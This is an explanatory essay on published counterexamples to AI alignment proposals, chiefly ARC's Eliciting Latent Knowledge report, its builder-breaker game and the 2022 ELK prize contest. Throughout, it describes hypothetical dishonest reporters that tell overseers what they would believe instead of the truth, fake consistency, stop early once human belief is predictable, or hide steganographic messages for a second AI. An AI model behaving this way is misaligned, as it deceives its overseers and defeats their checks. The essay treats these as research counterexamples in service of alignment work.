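# Published counterexamples to AI alignment schemes: what the record of failed proposals contains and how usable it is

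## What is a counterexample to an alignment scheme?

Artificial intelligence (AI) alignment is the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers intend. The problem arises because developers train modern AI systems on data instead of writing their behaviour line by line, and can check that behaviour only in the situations they think to try. An alignment scheme is a proposed method for getting the intended behaviour, described precisely enough that other people can test it on cases. One scheme has people rate the outcomes that an AI's plans would lead to, and trains the AI to choose highly rated plans. Another, debate, has two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a human judge.

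A counterexample to an alignment scheme is a described situation in which people follow the scheme as stated and still get the failure it was meant to prevent. Researchers who propose a scheme often publish the counterexample themselves, sometimes in the same document; in other cases a critic supplies it later. Over the years, these counterexamples have formed a scattered record of failed proposals.

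### The form of the claim

Suppose a firm lets an AI assistant pay its bills. The developers worry that the assistant might send large sums to the wrong people, so they propose that the software hold any payment above £1,000 until a manager approves it. They claim that no supplier will then receive more than £1,000 in a month without a manager's approval, whatever the assistant is like inside and whatever bills arrive.

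An assistant that sends one supplier £5,000 as ten payments of £500 would be a counterexample, because each payment goes through without the manager seeing it. It would count even if nobody had built such an assistant and only one assistant in a million would behave this way, because the developers made a claim about all of them.

More generally, let C be the class of cases that the claim covers, where each case fixes a world, an AI model and the people overseeing it. The proposer of a scheme S claims that S secures some property P in every one of them:

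for every case c in C, P holds when people follow S in c.

A counterexample is a single c in C where people follow S but P fails. A defender of the scheme can therefore argue either that c does not belong to C or that P would hold in c.

A defender can also concede the case and narrow the class. The developers might restrict their claim to assistants that never pay the same supplier twice in a month. The ten-payment assistant then falls outside C, and the claim is true by simple arithmetic. But the developers now have to establish that their own assistant belongs to the narrower class, and that is uncomfortably close to the thing they were worried about in the first place. Alternatively they could patch the scheme, so that the software holds any payment that would take a supplier's monthly total above £1,000. This keeps the class wide, but it is a new scheme with a new claim, and the search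 for counterexamples starts again. (An assistant that registers one supplier under ten names would probably do.)

Narrowing is a normal part of the research. In *My research methodology* (2021), the computer scientist Paul Christiano writes that when every scheme he can think of looks doomed, he goes back over the failure stories. Sometimes he adds an assumption about the world that would make alignment possible, then discards the stories that violate it. He thinks it is valuable to state such assumptions openly and to explain why it is acceptable for a scheme to fail in an unrealistic story.

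Other negative results are easy to confuse with counterexamples. An impossibility theorem proves that every scheme of some kind fails in at least one case. A counterexample defeats one scheme, or a family of schemes that rely on the same faulty step, and the next idea may escape it. A failed experiment shows that a particular system misbehaved under particular conditions. This is good evidence that the failure happens, but without an account of the cause, a reader cannot tell which other schemes would share it. When researchers merely drop an attempt, perhaps because the money ran out, they leave no failure case, and nobody learns whether the scheme would have worked.

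Christiano would like to move from counterexamples to a theorem. If failure stories accumulate and he can't think of a new algorithm, he tries to generalise them into one story about why alignment might be impossible. He counts this as a second way for his research to succeed.

### The builder–breaker game

The fullest statement of the rules comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which researches alignment theory. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) was ARC's first technical report, and ARC recommended it as the clearest way to understand the problems it works on and its methods. The report is about training a model to report what it knows, including facts that its human overseers cannot observe. In the running example, an AI guards a diamond. A predictor forecasts what the security camera will show, and an added component, the reporter, answers questions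 such as whether the diamond is still in the room. The schemes under test are ways of training the reporter to answer honestly.

ARC describes its research as a game between a builder, who proposes schemes, and a breaker, who describes how they might fail. One person can play both parts. Each round has five steps:

1. The builder proposes a training strategy.
2. The breaker proposes a test case in which the strategy might fail. This is a simplified world that specifies, among other things, how the predictor works and how the humans answer questions.
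3. The builder describes the reporter that training ought to produce in that test case.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training might produce instead.
5. The builder may argue that the breaker's scenario is implausible. The builder can press for more detail and look for an inconsistency, or argue that the strategy would produce the desired reporter after all.

If the builder wins the argument, the breaker returns to step 2 to find a new case. If the breaker wins, the builder returns to step 1 to find a new strategy. In practice, Christiano and colleagues often go back to step 3 first so that the builder can revise the desired reporter, perhaps by borrowing an idea from the bad one.

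The word "might" in step 4 matters. In ARC's opening round, the honest reporter and the bad one give identical answers on all the training data. ARC does not know which of them training would find, but it still counts the strategy as insufficient. The counterexample shows that the strategy is not guaranteed to work, without predicting that it will fail.

Any test case is allowed, however improbable, unless it is "logically inconsistent or physically impossible". ARC's own test case assumes that both the predictor and the humans reason with Bayes nets, which are networks of variables linked by probabilities. Christiano and colleagues concede that any real model would be messier, but they argue that it would be odd for a scheme to work on a messy model and fail on a tidy one, and they see no reason why messiness would make honesty easier to train.

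The bad reporter must also be one that training could produce. A reporter that answers correctly until 2022 and then says "banana" is logically possible, but ARC sets such cases aside, arguing that realistic regularisation (the pressure in training towards simpler models) would deal with them.

The breaker must also show that the failure is clear. For latent knowledge, this means arguing that the model understands the question, that its answer is unambiguously wrong, and that it has the information needed to detect the error. The failure is clear if a thief swaps the diamond for a fake and runs off with the original. It is unclear if someone replaces the diamond's carbon atoms one at a time over many years, because people could reasonably disagree about whether the diamond has gone.

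The builder and breaker usually leave some details unspecified. The breaker starts by trying to defeat a whole category of strategies at once. The builder fills in details only if that proves difficult, and those details give the breaker more to attack. Christiano and colleagues compare this to an informal mathematical proof, where vagueness is acceptable as long as someone could remove it on request. If a counterexample is hard to make precise, that suggests the players have trusted their intuitions too far.

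Christiano's earlier post shows how the builder's right of reply works. Imitative generalisation is a scheme that searches for a model of the world that a human can understand and use to predict some data, such as a video. Christiano imagined an AI that models the world atom by atom and reads its data off a simulation of the computer that stores them. To predict the video, the human would then need all the atomic facts. Any statement connecting atoms to things people care about would lower the model's prior probability without improving any prediction, so the search would leave it out. The human could predict every frame and still be unable to work out whether someone had tampered with the camera.

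This story turned out to be inconsistent, because a computer cannot run a detailed simulation of physics that includes the computer itself. Christiano then revised the story so that the AI reasons roughly about some parts of the world, as it must, but in terms lower-level or more alien than a human's. He found no contradiction in that version and went back to improving or replacing the scheme.

### The worst-case standard

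The game uses a worst-case standard, under which a scheme fails if any plausible case defeats it, however unlikely that case is. Christiano and colleagues adopt this standard because they fear that a method that works on human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, leaving too little time to find another. One example is a method that depends on the AI being unable to outwit people.

Christiano also expects the standard to make research easier in some respects, even though the bar is higher. Thinking of one way an algorithm could fail is often quicker than working out how it behaves in practice. Researchers can use toy cases, since the algorithm has to work there too, and the result does not depend on guessing correctly what future AI will look like. In 2021 he put the chance of finding a strategy with no plausible failure story at 25–50%. He expected that even a scheme that survived on paper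 would need a great deal of experimental work, and he thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no large theoretical insight was coming.

Cryptographers reason in a similar way, as Buck Shlegeris explains in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*. The inventors of public-key cryptography assumed that an eavesdropper reads every message. They did not believe this was usually true, but a method that is private under that assumption is private under any milder one. Shlegeris separates this reason for pessimism from the case where an AI is searching for gaps in its overseers' defences, which makes otherwise rare bad actions likely. Ordinary training does not search for bad models, so forecasting what it will produce requires estimating how common they are. Critics of the worst-case standard object that it ignores this frequency.

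The weak point in the standard is the word "plausible". A theorist who studies algorithms can write out in full a graph on which an algorithm runs slowly, but nobody can write out a story about the world in full. Christiano accepts that this gives the traditional theorist firmer ground, though he thinks the difference is mostly one of degree. He points out that early cryptographers also worked by telling stories about how someone might learn a secret, and only gradually arrived at formal definitions.

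Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, asked in the comments how to tell whether a failure story is compelling enough to justify looking for a new algorithm. Christiano replied that he treats a story as plausible until someone proves otherwise. This puts the burden of proof on the builder. It also makes any published counterexample provisional, since the scheme may be viable again if a reader finds an inconsistency in the counterexample years later.

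### Where the practice came from

The practice of looking for failures in advance is older than ARC's game. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, argued for it in 2015 in *Methodology of foreseeable difficulties*, a page on the reference website Arbital. His argument concerns AI systems that behave well up to some threshold of ability and worse beyond it. Watching such a system below the threshold does not reveal the problem, and in some cases even a perfect view of its reasoning would not, because the system has not yet formed the bad intention. Somebody therefore has to work out the failure beforehand. The page is unfinished, and its "Examples" section contains little more than a reminder to pick three.

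Yudkowsky's model was computer security. Arbital's *Show me what you've broken* takes its title from the security expert Bruce Schneier, who observed that anyone can invent a system that he himself cannot break. An inventor's confidence therefore means little until he has shown that he can break other people's systems. Arbital's *AI safety mindset* also concludes that designers should submit their schemes to outside scrutiny. Christiano did this in *prize for probable problems*, where he offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his preferred approach was doomed.

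ARC's report cites Yudkowsky's 2015 page as related work and explains how its method differs. Christiano and colleagues are more interested in the day-to-day process of producing research than in the philosophy behind it. They are more open to "weird" counterexamples, those that seem plausible but unlikely. They also do not claim that their method is necessary for aligning powerful AI. They use it roughly as theoretical fields use proof or empirical fields use experiment.

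They hoped the game would end either with a solution that works on paper and is ready for practical testing, or with a test case that defeats every algorithm they can think of and weakens the intuition that a solution should exist. Until then, each round the breaker wins adds a defeated scheme to the record. What does that record now contain, and how much of it is still valid? Can it be used by human researchers deciding what to try next, or by the AI systems that have begun to do research alongside them?

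## How did the first strategies for eliciting latent knowledge fail?

In their 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), Christiano and colleagues played nine rounds of the builder–breaker game. The builder changes the reporter's training data in four rounds and penalises some feature of the reporter itself in the other five. The breaker wins all nine, but some wins are much less secure than others, and nearly every one depends on an assumption that the earlier rounds did not need.

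### The SmartVault

The diamond sits in the SmartVault, a building whose sensors and actuators work together in ways too complicated for the owners to follow, so they let an AI operate it. The AI's predictor takes recent camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions, and forecasts what the cameras will show. People judge some of these forecasts, the developers train a model to imitate the judgments, and the AI searches for actions whose forecast footage the model would rate highly.

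The search rates plans only by their footage, so a plan that swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, or makes the camera show an old picture, can score as highly as one that protects the diamond. More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to rely on them, partly because a sophisticated enough plan might get round any set of sensors. They also think it would be a bad sign if owners had to keep buying sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system.

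The predictor does seem to have the missing information. If it correctly forecasts that the camera will still show a diamond after some hacking, its internal computation must reflect the hacking. The reporter is a second output attached to the predictor, and it shares the computation that works out what is going on. If the reporter answers honestly about whether the diamond is still on its pedestal, people can reject any plan that involves tampering without knowing how the tampering works.

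Whether training would produce an honest reporter is the whole problem. Write s for everything the predictor has inferred about a scene, and v(s) for the part that people can see, which is the video and the list of actions. For a question q, the two reporters from the opening round of the game are:

direct translator: answer = T(s, q)

human simulator: answer = H(v(s), q)

T converts the predictor's variables into human ones. Suppose people think of the diamond as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" or "out of the country", while the predictor records what is at each point in space. T finds the point where the diamond is and looks up which human category contains it. H uses only the footage and the actions, and gives the answer a person would reach from them.

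The developers can only label scenes that people understand. In those scenes the person watching gets the answer right, so H(v(s), q) and T(s, q) are both the true answer. The two reporters therefore have the same loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Their answers differ only in scenes that would fool people, and nobody can label those reliably.

Labelling mistakes would make things worse. Astral Codex Ten's essay *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) gives a simple example, in which someone tries to teach a language model honesty by marking its answers right or wrong, but marks one incorrectly. The rule "say what the questioner thinks is true" still fits all the marks, while "tell the truth" no longer does. Eliezer Yudkowsky had earlier described essentially the same problem and put more weight on such errors than Christiano and colleagues, who mostly set them aside. They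 think developers could make these errors very rare, for instance by penalising an answer only when it is clearly worse than some alternative. They also expect that a method which favoured the direct translator on perfect data would tolerate a few mistakes. The rest of this section assumes perfect labels, which makes the builder's task easier.

### Better training data

The simplest strategy is to train the reporter on easy questions and hope that it also answers hard ones honestly. The developers let a weak AI run the SmartVault, so that people can follow everything it does, including its clumsy attempts at tampering. This might well work, because the predictor has already worked out what is happening, and translating its conclusions may be the most natural way to answer. But the human simulator also gets all the easy questions right, so the training data can't rule it out. This counterexample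 assumes only that the predictor and the human use different models of the world.

The builder next proposes getting labels from someone who knows more than the observers do. A trusted human operates the SmartVault, tries to fool observers watching the footage, and then labels the scene. Suppose the camera has a hundred software vulnerabilities that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. An observer checks for 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing, and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that simulates the observer now gives the wrong answer on a training example.

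The breaker replies with a better simulator, a reporter that does the best inference it can within the human's model and checks for all hundred vulnerabilities. This works because the operator and the observer share the same general picture of the world, and the observer would have understood the plan if the operator had explained it. The simulator misses the operator's tampering only when the predictor missed it too, and then the direct translator is also wrong, so no training example favours the direct translator any more.

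This reporter fails later, when the SmartVault uses knowledge that the human's model lacks entirely. It might exploit a fact about transistors that corrupts the computer's memory under conditions that look harmless to any engineer. The counterexample to operator labels therefore also assumes that the AI knows relevant things about the world that people do not. This assumption seems mild for a system that is supposed to be much more capable than its owners.

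If the problem is human ignorance, AI assistants could help people learn. Christiano and colleagues use "doing science" to mean all the ordinary ways people improve their picture of the world, from reading books to running experiments. They suppose that developers can safely speed this up using debate or related methods, which break a hard task into pieces small enough for a person to check. They know of many possible problems with these methods but assume, for the sake of argument, that all of them have been solved. A better-informed operator could then stage and label attacks that nobody using the original human model would recognise.

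The breaker next objects that science may need more computation to reach the knowledge that the predictor acquired by gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network step by step to reduce its error. Christiano and colleagues compare a more powerful future version of AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts protein structures, with a system that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. The second could easily take far more computation to train. A bad reporter could then reason within the best model of the world that science can produce with the available computation, and nobody would catch it in training.

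This argument depends on the requirement that any solution be competitive, meaning that it uses only a little more computation than training the same AI without safety measures. If computation were unlimited, the breaker would have to make the much stronger claim that science could never catch up. Christiano and colleagues accept that a builder might show that groups of people doing science can learn whatever gradient descent can learn, but they do not see how the argument would go.

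The fourth data strategy is meant to remove the difference in efficiency through imitative generalisation, which here means searching over possible changes to the human's model. For each change, a trained function estimates what a person would predict after adopting it. The search keeps the change that leads to the best predictions, with a penalty for changes people find improbable. In the best case, this finds the most predictive model that the computing budget allows, and the operator then uses that model to stage and label attacks.

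But the best model may not contain the concept of a diamond. The builder hoped the model would gain a better account of transistors while keeping familiar ideas such as "diamond" and "robber". Nothing guarantees that those ideas survive. If they don't, people could predict the video but not label anything else, as in Christiano's story of the AI that models the world atom by atom. A model could also keep the words but change what they refer to, which would be worse if nobody noticed. The added assumption is an ontology mismatch, meaning that the AI's most useful categories do not line up with human ones.

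Christiano and colleagues do not think this settles the question. They compare the problem to receiving the code for a simulation of our universe from the aliens who run it. Discovering the simulation's rules unaided might take tens of thousands of years, but someone who could watch the code run might need only a few years to find the part that corresponds to everyday life, and might then recognise the correspondence as obviously right. They want an account of how anyone would recognise the right correspondence in any model they might be given. Without one, developers who search for a mapping that fits their labels may find the human simulator again.

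When announcing the report, ARC described the core difficulty as ontology identification, the task of finding the right mapping. An older proposal for solving it matches the states of two models by how they behave, and it has the same weakness. If someone has tampered with the sensors so that one state looks exactly like another, the method pairs the tampered state with the untampered one it resembles, because that pairing best reproduces what people expect to see next.

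As described in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the announcement of ARC's later contest, the problem also favours the builder by assuming that both models reflect the same underlying reality and that some correct mapping between them exists. Christiano and colleagues admit that they cannot say precisely what the mapping should do, or even why we should expect one to exist. They can proceed without a general answer because each counterexample needs only one situation in which the honest answer is clear.

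### Penalties on the reporter

Data alone had not separated the two reporters, so the builder starts to look inside them. The remaining strategies all add a penalty during training:

total loss = loss on the questions + λ × penalty on the reporter

The number λ is the weight on the penalty. With perfect labels, the two reporters do equally well on the questions, so training selects the one with the lower penalty. The builder needs a penalty that is lower for the direct translator in every test case.

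An obvious strategy is to penalise complex reporters. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while the direct translator only has to match each human concept to its representation in the predictor. The developers could even train a separate reporter for one narrow question, such as where the diamonds are, so that the translator needs only a few concepts.

However, the human model stays the same size as the predictor grows. The translator may then need longer and longer definitions, and at some point simulating a human becomes simpler than translating. Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor that represents the world in terms of low-level physics, and a translator that must work out from this how many people are in a room. Each extra layer between the two descriptions, from rigid bodies down through molecules and atoms to fields, makes the conversion harder.

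They give a more exact version using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to three simple rules. People in this imaginary world see only how many cells are alive in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and they explain what they see in terms of objects, such as one that moves diagonally at a steady speed. The predictor tracks every cell. A direct translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object, so its length grows in proportion to the size of the pattern. The human simulator stores only people's rules of thumb about how objects behave, and these grow more slowly. If the objects are big enough, the direct translator is the more complicated program. It can also be slower, because it has to check every cell in the pattern.

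The builder next proposes penalizing computation time. A human simulator has to reason through the human's whole model to answer even one question, whereas a direct translator can look the answer up. But looking it up in a predictor with 10^13 variables may also take a lot of computation, and if the human simulator always took the same amount of time, the argument about complexity would apply here too.

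It does not carry over so easily, because the human simulator that survived the operator's tricks does the best inference it can, and some inference problems are very hard. An observer who sees an encrypted message, for example, would need an impractical amount of computation to recover the original text. The direct translator may be able to reuse inference that the predictor has already done, an advantage that could grow with the predictor. To win, the breaker has to assume that the inference problems in the training scenes are fairly easy for someone using the human's model. That may be true, and hard problems such as encryption could defeat both reporters equally and so favour neither.

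Christiano and colleagues say that this counterexample leaves much more hope than the earlier ones, and they leave open whether the strategy can work. Somebody might construct training scenes that take a simulator a lot of computation and an honest reporter very little. Christiano and colleagues would also be happy to show that the fastest reporter uses direct translation somewhere inside it, even if honesty is not the fastest policy overall, because developers might then be able to extract that part.

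### The robber who tampers first

Another computation penalty depends on which of the predictor's variables the reporter uses. If the predictor works through events in order, it produces the final footage last. An honest reporter doesn't need that footage, because it can read off the theft as soon as the predictor has worked out that it happens. A human simulator has to wait for the footage in case a later clue gives the robber away. For instance, a fake screen in front of the camera might rip. So the builder penalizes each reporter for all the computation needed to produce the variables it reads, plus any computation it does itself.

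The breaker's reply is the most intricate counterexample in the report. It concerns a robber who interferes with the camera before it is clear whether he will steal anything. Some made-up costs help to show how it works. Suppose that the predictor simulates the evening in three stages, each costing 100 units of computation:

1. The robber rigs the camera so that it will go on showing a safe diamond. He is very competent and leaves no clue that a person could notice.
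2. He takes the diamond if he can do so undetected, which he can.
3. The evening ends, and the footage shows the diamond on its pedestal.

The question is whether the diamond is still in the room. The direct translator reads the first two stages, incurs a penalty of 200 units plus a little for the translation, and outputs "no". The original human simulator reads all three stages, incurs a penalty of 300 units plus an amount for simulating a person's reasoning, and outputs "yes". The penalty is lower for the direct translator, which is the honest one, as the builder intended.

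A reporter could instead pause after each stage and spend 5 units looking for an argument that it can stop. An honest version would stop and say "yes" only if it found an argument that the diamond will be in the room. The breaker's version also stops if it finds an argument that the human will believe the diamond is in the room. After stage 1, nobody can tell whether there will be a theft, but it is already certain that the human would not notice one. The breaker's reporter therefore stops there, having spent 105 units, and answers "yes" just before the robber takes the diamond.

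The developers do not train on this scene, since it would fool them, so the shortcut has to save computation on scenes that people understand. In those scenes people are never wrong, so "the diamond is safe or people will think it is" holds exactly when "the diamond is safe" holds. The dishonest reporter therefore gives the same answers as the honest one but has an extra chance to finish early. If the human's belief can ever be predicted before the truth in training, and the search for arguments takes little enough computation, the dishonest reporter uses less computation on average and the penalty favours it.

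The added assumption is that it can become clear what people will believe before it becomes clear what is true. The search for arguments must also take much less computation than running the predictor for another stage, which is plausible if the predictor is enormous. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the search might use a faster, rougher simulation that is only sometimes confident. They also point out that the SmartVault's own actions might rig the camera, without any robber. The AI is searching for plans that lead the reporter to say that all is well, and rigging the camera this way could be the only kind of tampering that gets that answer.

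The builder still gains something from this failure. Half of the dishonest reporter's stopping rule depends on whether the diamond will really be in the room, and the reporter has to do something like direct translation to check that. If developers knew what other shortcuts the reporter used, they could train a translator with those shortcuts attached and remove them afterwards. In general they would not know the shortcuts, though imitative generalisation might help to find them. Christiano and colleagues think it plausible, but less than 50% likely, that improved penalties could force a typical bad reporter to use direct translation internally.

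### Checking the reporter's story

The two remaining penalties are meant to expose a human simulator by changing its circumstances. A direct translator is specific to one predictor. It might detect a diamond by checking whether that predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal, a test that would produce gibberish with a different predictor. A human simulator needs only the variables that represent the video, so it would work with almost any predictor. Astral Codex Ten compares this to testing a suspicious translator of Chinese by secretly playing a recording in Japanese or Klingon. A translation that is just as fluent as before shows that the translator has been making it up.

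The penalty is roughly the logarithm of the number of predictors with which the reporter gives plausible answers. Christiano and colleagues' deeper reason for using it, beyond the translator test, is that a good translator between two models contains information about both. Given the human's model and the translator, it takes less extra information to specify the predictor. Describing the predictor and the translator together might therefore take fewer parameters than describing the predictor and a human simulator.

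A bad reporter can avoid the penalty by storing a description of its own predictor. Before answering, it spot-checks the predictor against the description, which takes hardly any time. If they match, it behaves as a human simulator, and otherwise it outputs nonsense. It works with exactly one predictor, so it gets the best possible score. The reporter has to store the description, so the breaker assumes that the predictor is simple to describe. This is compatible with the earlier assumption that the predictor is very large, because a few laws of physics can govern a huge number of atoms.

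A good predictor of a room with people in it needs the laws of physics and also information about how the atoms are likely to be arranged at the start. That information includes everything the predictor has learned about human psychology, which is very complex. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this saves the strategy, since a human simulator would be just as useful as a direct translator for describing the human part of the predictor. But they say that the question "isn't completely settled".

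The last penalty is for inconsistency across scenes. A human simulator treats each scene separately and gives the answer a person would find most convincing. Someone who compares many of its answers might notice that it reports tampering in one scene but denies it in another where the actions were almost the same but not visible.

A statistical version of this check can catch subtler cases. Suppose in some set of scenes the SmartVault has a 1% chance of stopping a robbery and a 1% chance of tampering with the sensors so that the diamond only looks safe. Some action sequences have a feature X, perhaps repeated access to one location in memory. People can see X but don't think it matters, so they still put the chance of tampering at 1%. The predictor has learned that X helps to corrupt the camera and assigns tampering a probability of 49%.

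Given X, the predictor gives about a 50% chance that the diamond will look safe, while a person would give 2%. The human simulator explains the predictor's footage as a person would. Tampering and a successful defence would seem equally likely to a person, so the simulator splits the 50% evenly and reports a 25% chance of each. It reports a chance of well under 1% that both happened, because either one is enough to explain why the diamond looks safe. If the two events were independent, the chance of both would be about 6%. The direct translator reports 49% for tampering, 1% for a successful defence and about 0.5% for both, which is what independence implies.

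| Given feature X | Tampering | Diamond defended | Both | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | under 1% | about 6% |
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | about 0.5% | about 0.5% |

The human simulator's two explanations crowd each other out, and developers could penalise that pattern. (In cases where people overestimate how often the diamond will look safe, the correlation runs the other way, and so would the penalty.)

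The breaker now needs a reporter that adjusts its answers to look consistent. It could start from the human simulator's answers, search for groups of facts where the suspicious correlation would appear, and shift its answers in the opposite direction without changing what it says about the footage. With enough of these adjustments, the reporter would look more consistent than an honest one. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some way of cheating always exists, because otherwise consistency checks alone could establish the truth, whereas in practice people also rely on assumptions such as a preference for simple theories.

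Cheating must also take little computation. To adjust its answers in the right direction, the reporter has to identify where people's expectations are wrong, which might require running the enormous predictor on many extra scenes. The breaker proposes using a model of intermediate size instead. If the human's model has size N and the predictor has size 10^12 × N, a model of size 2N might reveal enough of people's mistakes with a tiny fraction of the computation.

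I find this the least convincing of the nine wins, and Christiano and colleagues themselves call the argument "very far from watertight".

A comparison with complexity theory suggests why consistency checks might favor honesty. A single prover can work out the most persuasive thing to tell a questioner, but two provers who cannot communicate have a much harder task, because their stories must agree and neither knows what the other has been asked. A reporter whose answers are checked across randomly chosen scenes is in a similar position, and some check may exist that makes honesty far easier than lying consistently.

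### What the nine rounds leave open

The assumptions accumulate over the rounds, and it is not obvious that one realistic test case could satisfy them all. The physics examples work well against the penalties, because a world of atoms is huge, simple to describe and laborious to translate. But Christiano and colleagues do not expect AI systems to differ from people mainly in how they understand physics. If one did, they think human science would be unusually likely to beat gradient descent, and a suitable penalty unusually likely to pick out the right translation. That is in tension with the assumption used to defeat AI-assisted science. They worry most about messy mismatches, in which the AI's thinking has no tidy description at any level, and these are much harder to turn into a precise counterexample.

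*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes an initial impression that the core of the problem was finding any training objective that prefers the direct translator. By the end, the report says that several of its techniques seem to handle the simplest version of the human simulator, and it is no longer sure that any fundamental difficulty exists. If one does, the report doubts that anyone has produced a counterexample that captures it cleanly.

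Two other ideas in the appendices have no clear counterexample, mainly because they are too vague to attack. One is to specify only part of the reporter and use consistency to determine the rest. A person might say that diamonds are rare, hard and sparkly, and let the search find whatever in the predictor fits. This could make honest reporters much simpler, but only if the description somehow excludes the human simulator, which also fits. The other idea, which excites Christiano and colleagues most, is to examine why a reporter's answers are consistent. An honest reporter's answers are consistent because the predictor's picture of the world is, while a human simulator's are consistent because it searches for a consistent story. Christiano and colleagues do not yet have a definition of a "reason" that would let developers penalise reporters whose answers are consistent for the second reason.

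The nine rounds barely touch another family of counterexamples. A predictor might train a smaller model while working out what will happen, and that inner model could have latent knowledge too. The reporter would then have to extract an honest reporter from the inner model, and might extract a human simulator instead. Christiano and colleagues could not say whether ontology identification makes up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty.

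*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* suggests that developers who need something at short notice use many of the defeated strategies together. They would train a varied set of reporters and treat a plan as suspect if any of them reports tampering. A human simulator fails by giving false reassurance, so when the reporters disagree, the alarming answer is more likely to be the honest one. This reasoning doesn't hold if training rewards any reporter for being alarming or merely for being different.

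Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%. Astral Codex Ten reports that by April 2022 his co-author Mark Xu thought they had mostly ruled out a simple trick but had not hit a core obstruction, and that he put the chance of a full solution at perhaps a third. ARC had by then invited outsiders to propose strategies, and it responded to some of their proposals in *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*.

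| Strategy | Counterexample | Added assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Train on easy questions | Human simulator | The predictor and the human model the world differently |
| Use a human operator's labels | Best possible inference in the human's model | The AI knows things that are missing from the human's model |
| Use AI to speed up human science | Inference in the best model that science can afford | Gradient descent learns some things more cheaply than science |
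| Have humans adopt the best model found | Nobody can label the scenes | Familiar concepts vanish from the best model |
| Penalise complexity | Human simulator is simpler | The predictor is very large, so translation is complicated |
| Penalise computation time (left open) | Human simulator is faster | Training scenes need only easy inference in the human's model |
| Penalise use of late-computed variables | Reporter stops once the human's belief is predictable | Belief can be predictable before the truth, and noticing this is cheap |
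| Penalise working with many predictors (not fully settled) | Human simulator that first checks its predictor | The predictor is large but simple to describe |
| Penalise inconsistent answers (weak) | Reporter that fakes consistency | Faking is possible, and its cost does not grow with the predictor |

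## What did the open contest on latent knowledge add?

In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for strategies better than the nine it had already defeated with its own counterexamples, and it received 197 proposals. According to *ELK prize results* (ARC, 2022), 32 proposals won between $5,000 and $20,000 each and another 24 received honourable mentions worth $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000.

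Entrants could win a prize without solving the problem. Under the rules in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a proposal qualified if it survived every counterexample ARC had listed so far, so that the breaker would need to assume something new about the test case to defeat it. Alternatively, an entrant could argue that some of ARC's existing assumptions were impossible or contradicted each other. A prize therefore meant that ARC had to extend its list of pessimistic assumptions. ARC admits to many fuzzy judgment calls and to slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest, and warns against reading much into the lack of a prize.

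ARC grouped about 90% of the submissions by the counterexample that defeats them. Proposals that look quite different are in the same group if the same bad reporter defeats them, and that reporter is nearly always a human simulator with some extra trick.

### Answers that help a second AI

A theft that leaves no trace in the footage changes the direct translator's answers but not the human simulator's. Several entrants therefore proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state. But a bad reporter can use that state as a random seed to choose which world to describe, from among those a person would consider compatible with the footage. ARC had already listed this counterexample, so the best of these proposals got honourable mentions.

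The improved version rewards useful variation. Developers train a second AI to do a task using the reporter's answers, and score the reporter by how much its answers help. The most common task was guessing the predictor's activations, the numbers its network computes while processing a scene. A second AI with limited computation should get little help from random answers, while honest answers give it the facts in a simple form.

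However, the reporter can hide messages in its answers (steganography). It can vary the wording without changing the meaning, or it can answer the questions that people are unsure about in a code agreed with the second AI. Suppose there are ten independent yes-or-no questions of that kind, and the true answer to each is "no" 99% of the time. Ten honest answers then carry less than one bit of information in total, while ten freely chosen answers can carry ten bits, so the dishonest reporter is more helpful. ARC thinks such channels are essentially always available, so proposals vulnerable to this trick also received only honourable mentions.

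The prizewinning versions tried to stop the reporter from hiding messages in its answers. Some stripped out the wording or allowed only a few possible answers, and others required the answers to be consistent with each other. ARC's reply is a reporter that hides its message in its choice of which consistent world to describe. If nothing in the room depends on the dark side of the moon, the reporter can say anything about the moon without contradicting its other answers. Developers could avoid irrelevant questions, but wherever a person thinks tampering is possible, the footage also leaves relevant facts open, including whether any tampering took place. The reporter can therefore use even that answer to encode its message.

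ARC concedes that encoding a message this way may not be tractable in general. It assumes that the encoding is tractable in some cases, and counts this as a substantive new assumption.

### Continuity

Sam Marks received $20,000, the largest award in ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, which lists no other prizewinner under continuity. A robber might put a screen in front of the camera, showing a film of the room with the diamond in it. The screen takes a second to go up on his first attempt and half as long on each later one, until on the tenth it goes up between two frames, too fast for anyone watching to notice. The world hardly changes between the ninth and tenth attempts, so the direct translator's answers hardly change either. The human simulator, however, reports a theft on each of the first nine attempts and a safe diamond on the tenth.

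Developers could look for pairs of scenes in which the predictor's activations are close together, and penalise the reporter if its answers are far apart. This requires no labels, so it could cover the scenes that would fool people.

The counterexample is a predictor whose activations don't vary smoothly with the world. It might represent the world as a list of sentences, where inserting "not" is a tiny change that reverses a fact. The direct translator's answers then have to change abruptly, and a human simulator may well be smoother. Requiring the predictor to learn a smoother representation doesn't obviously help, because such a representation may not exist. A small change in a ball's momentum can also produce an abrupt change in its position a few seconds later, so some properties developers might use to enforce smoothness are themselves discontinuous. ARC had found no definition of continuity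 that avoids these problems.

### Interventions on the predictor

Abram Demski's proposal uses the reporter to edit the predictor:

1. A person questions the reporter about a scene.
2. The person, or a random procedure, picks a hypothetical, such as "what if the trapdoor had jammed?"
3. The developers find the smallest change to the predictor's internal state that makes the reporter say the trapdoor jammed.
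4. They recompute everything in the predictor that depends on what they changed.
5. The reporter answers further questions about the altered scene, and a person judges whether the answers are plausible.

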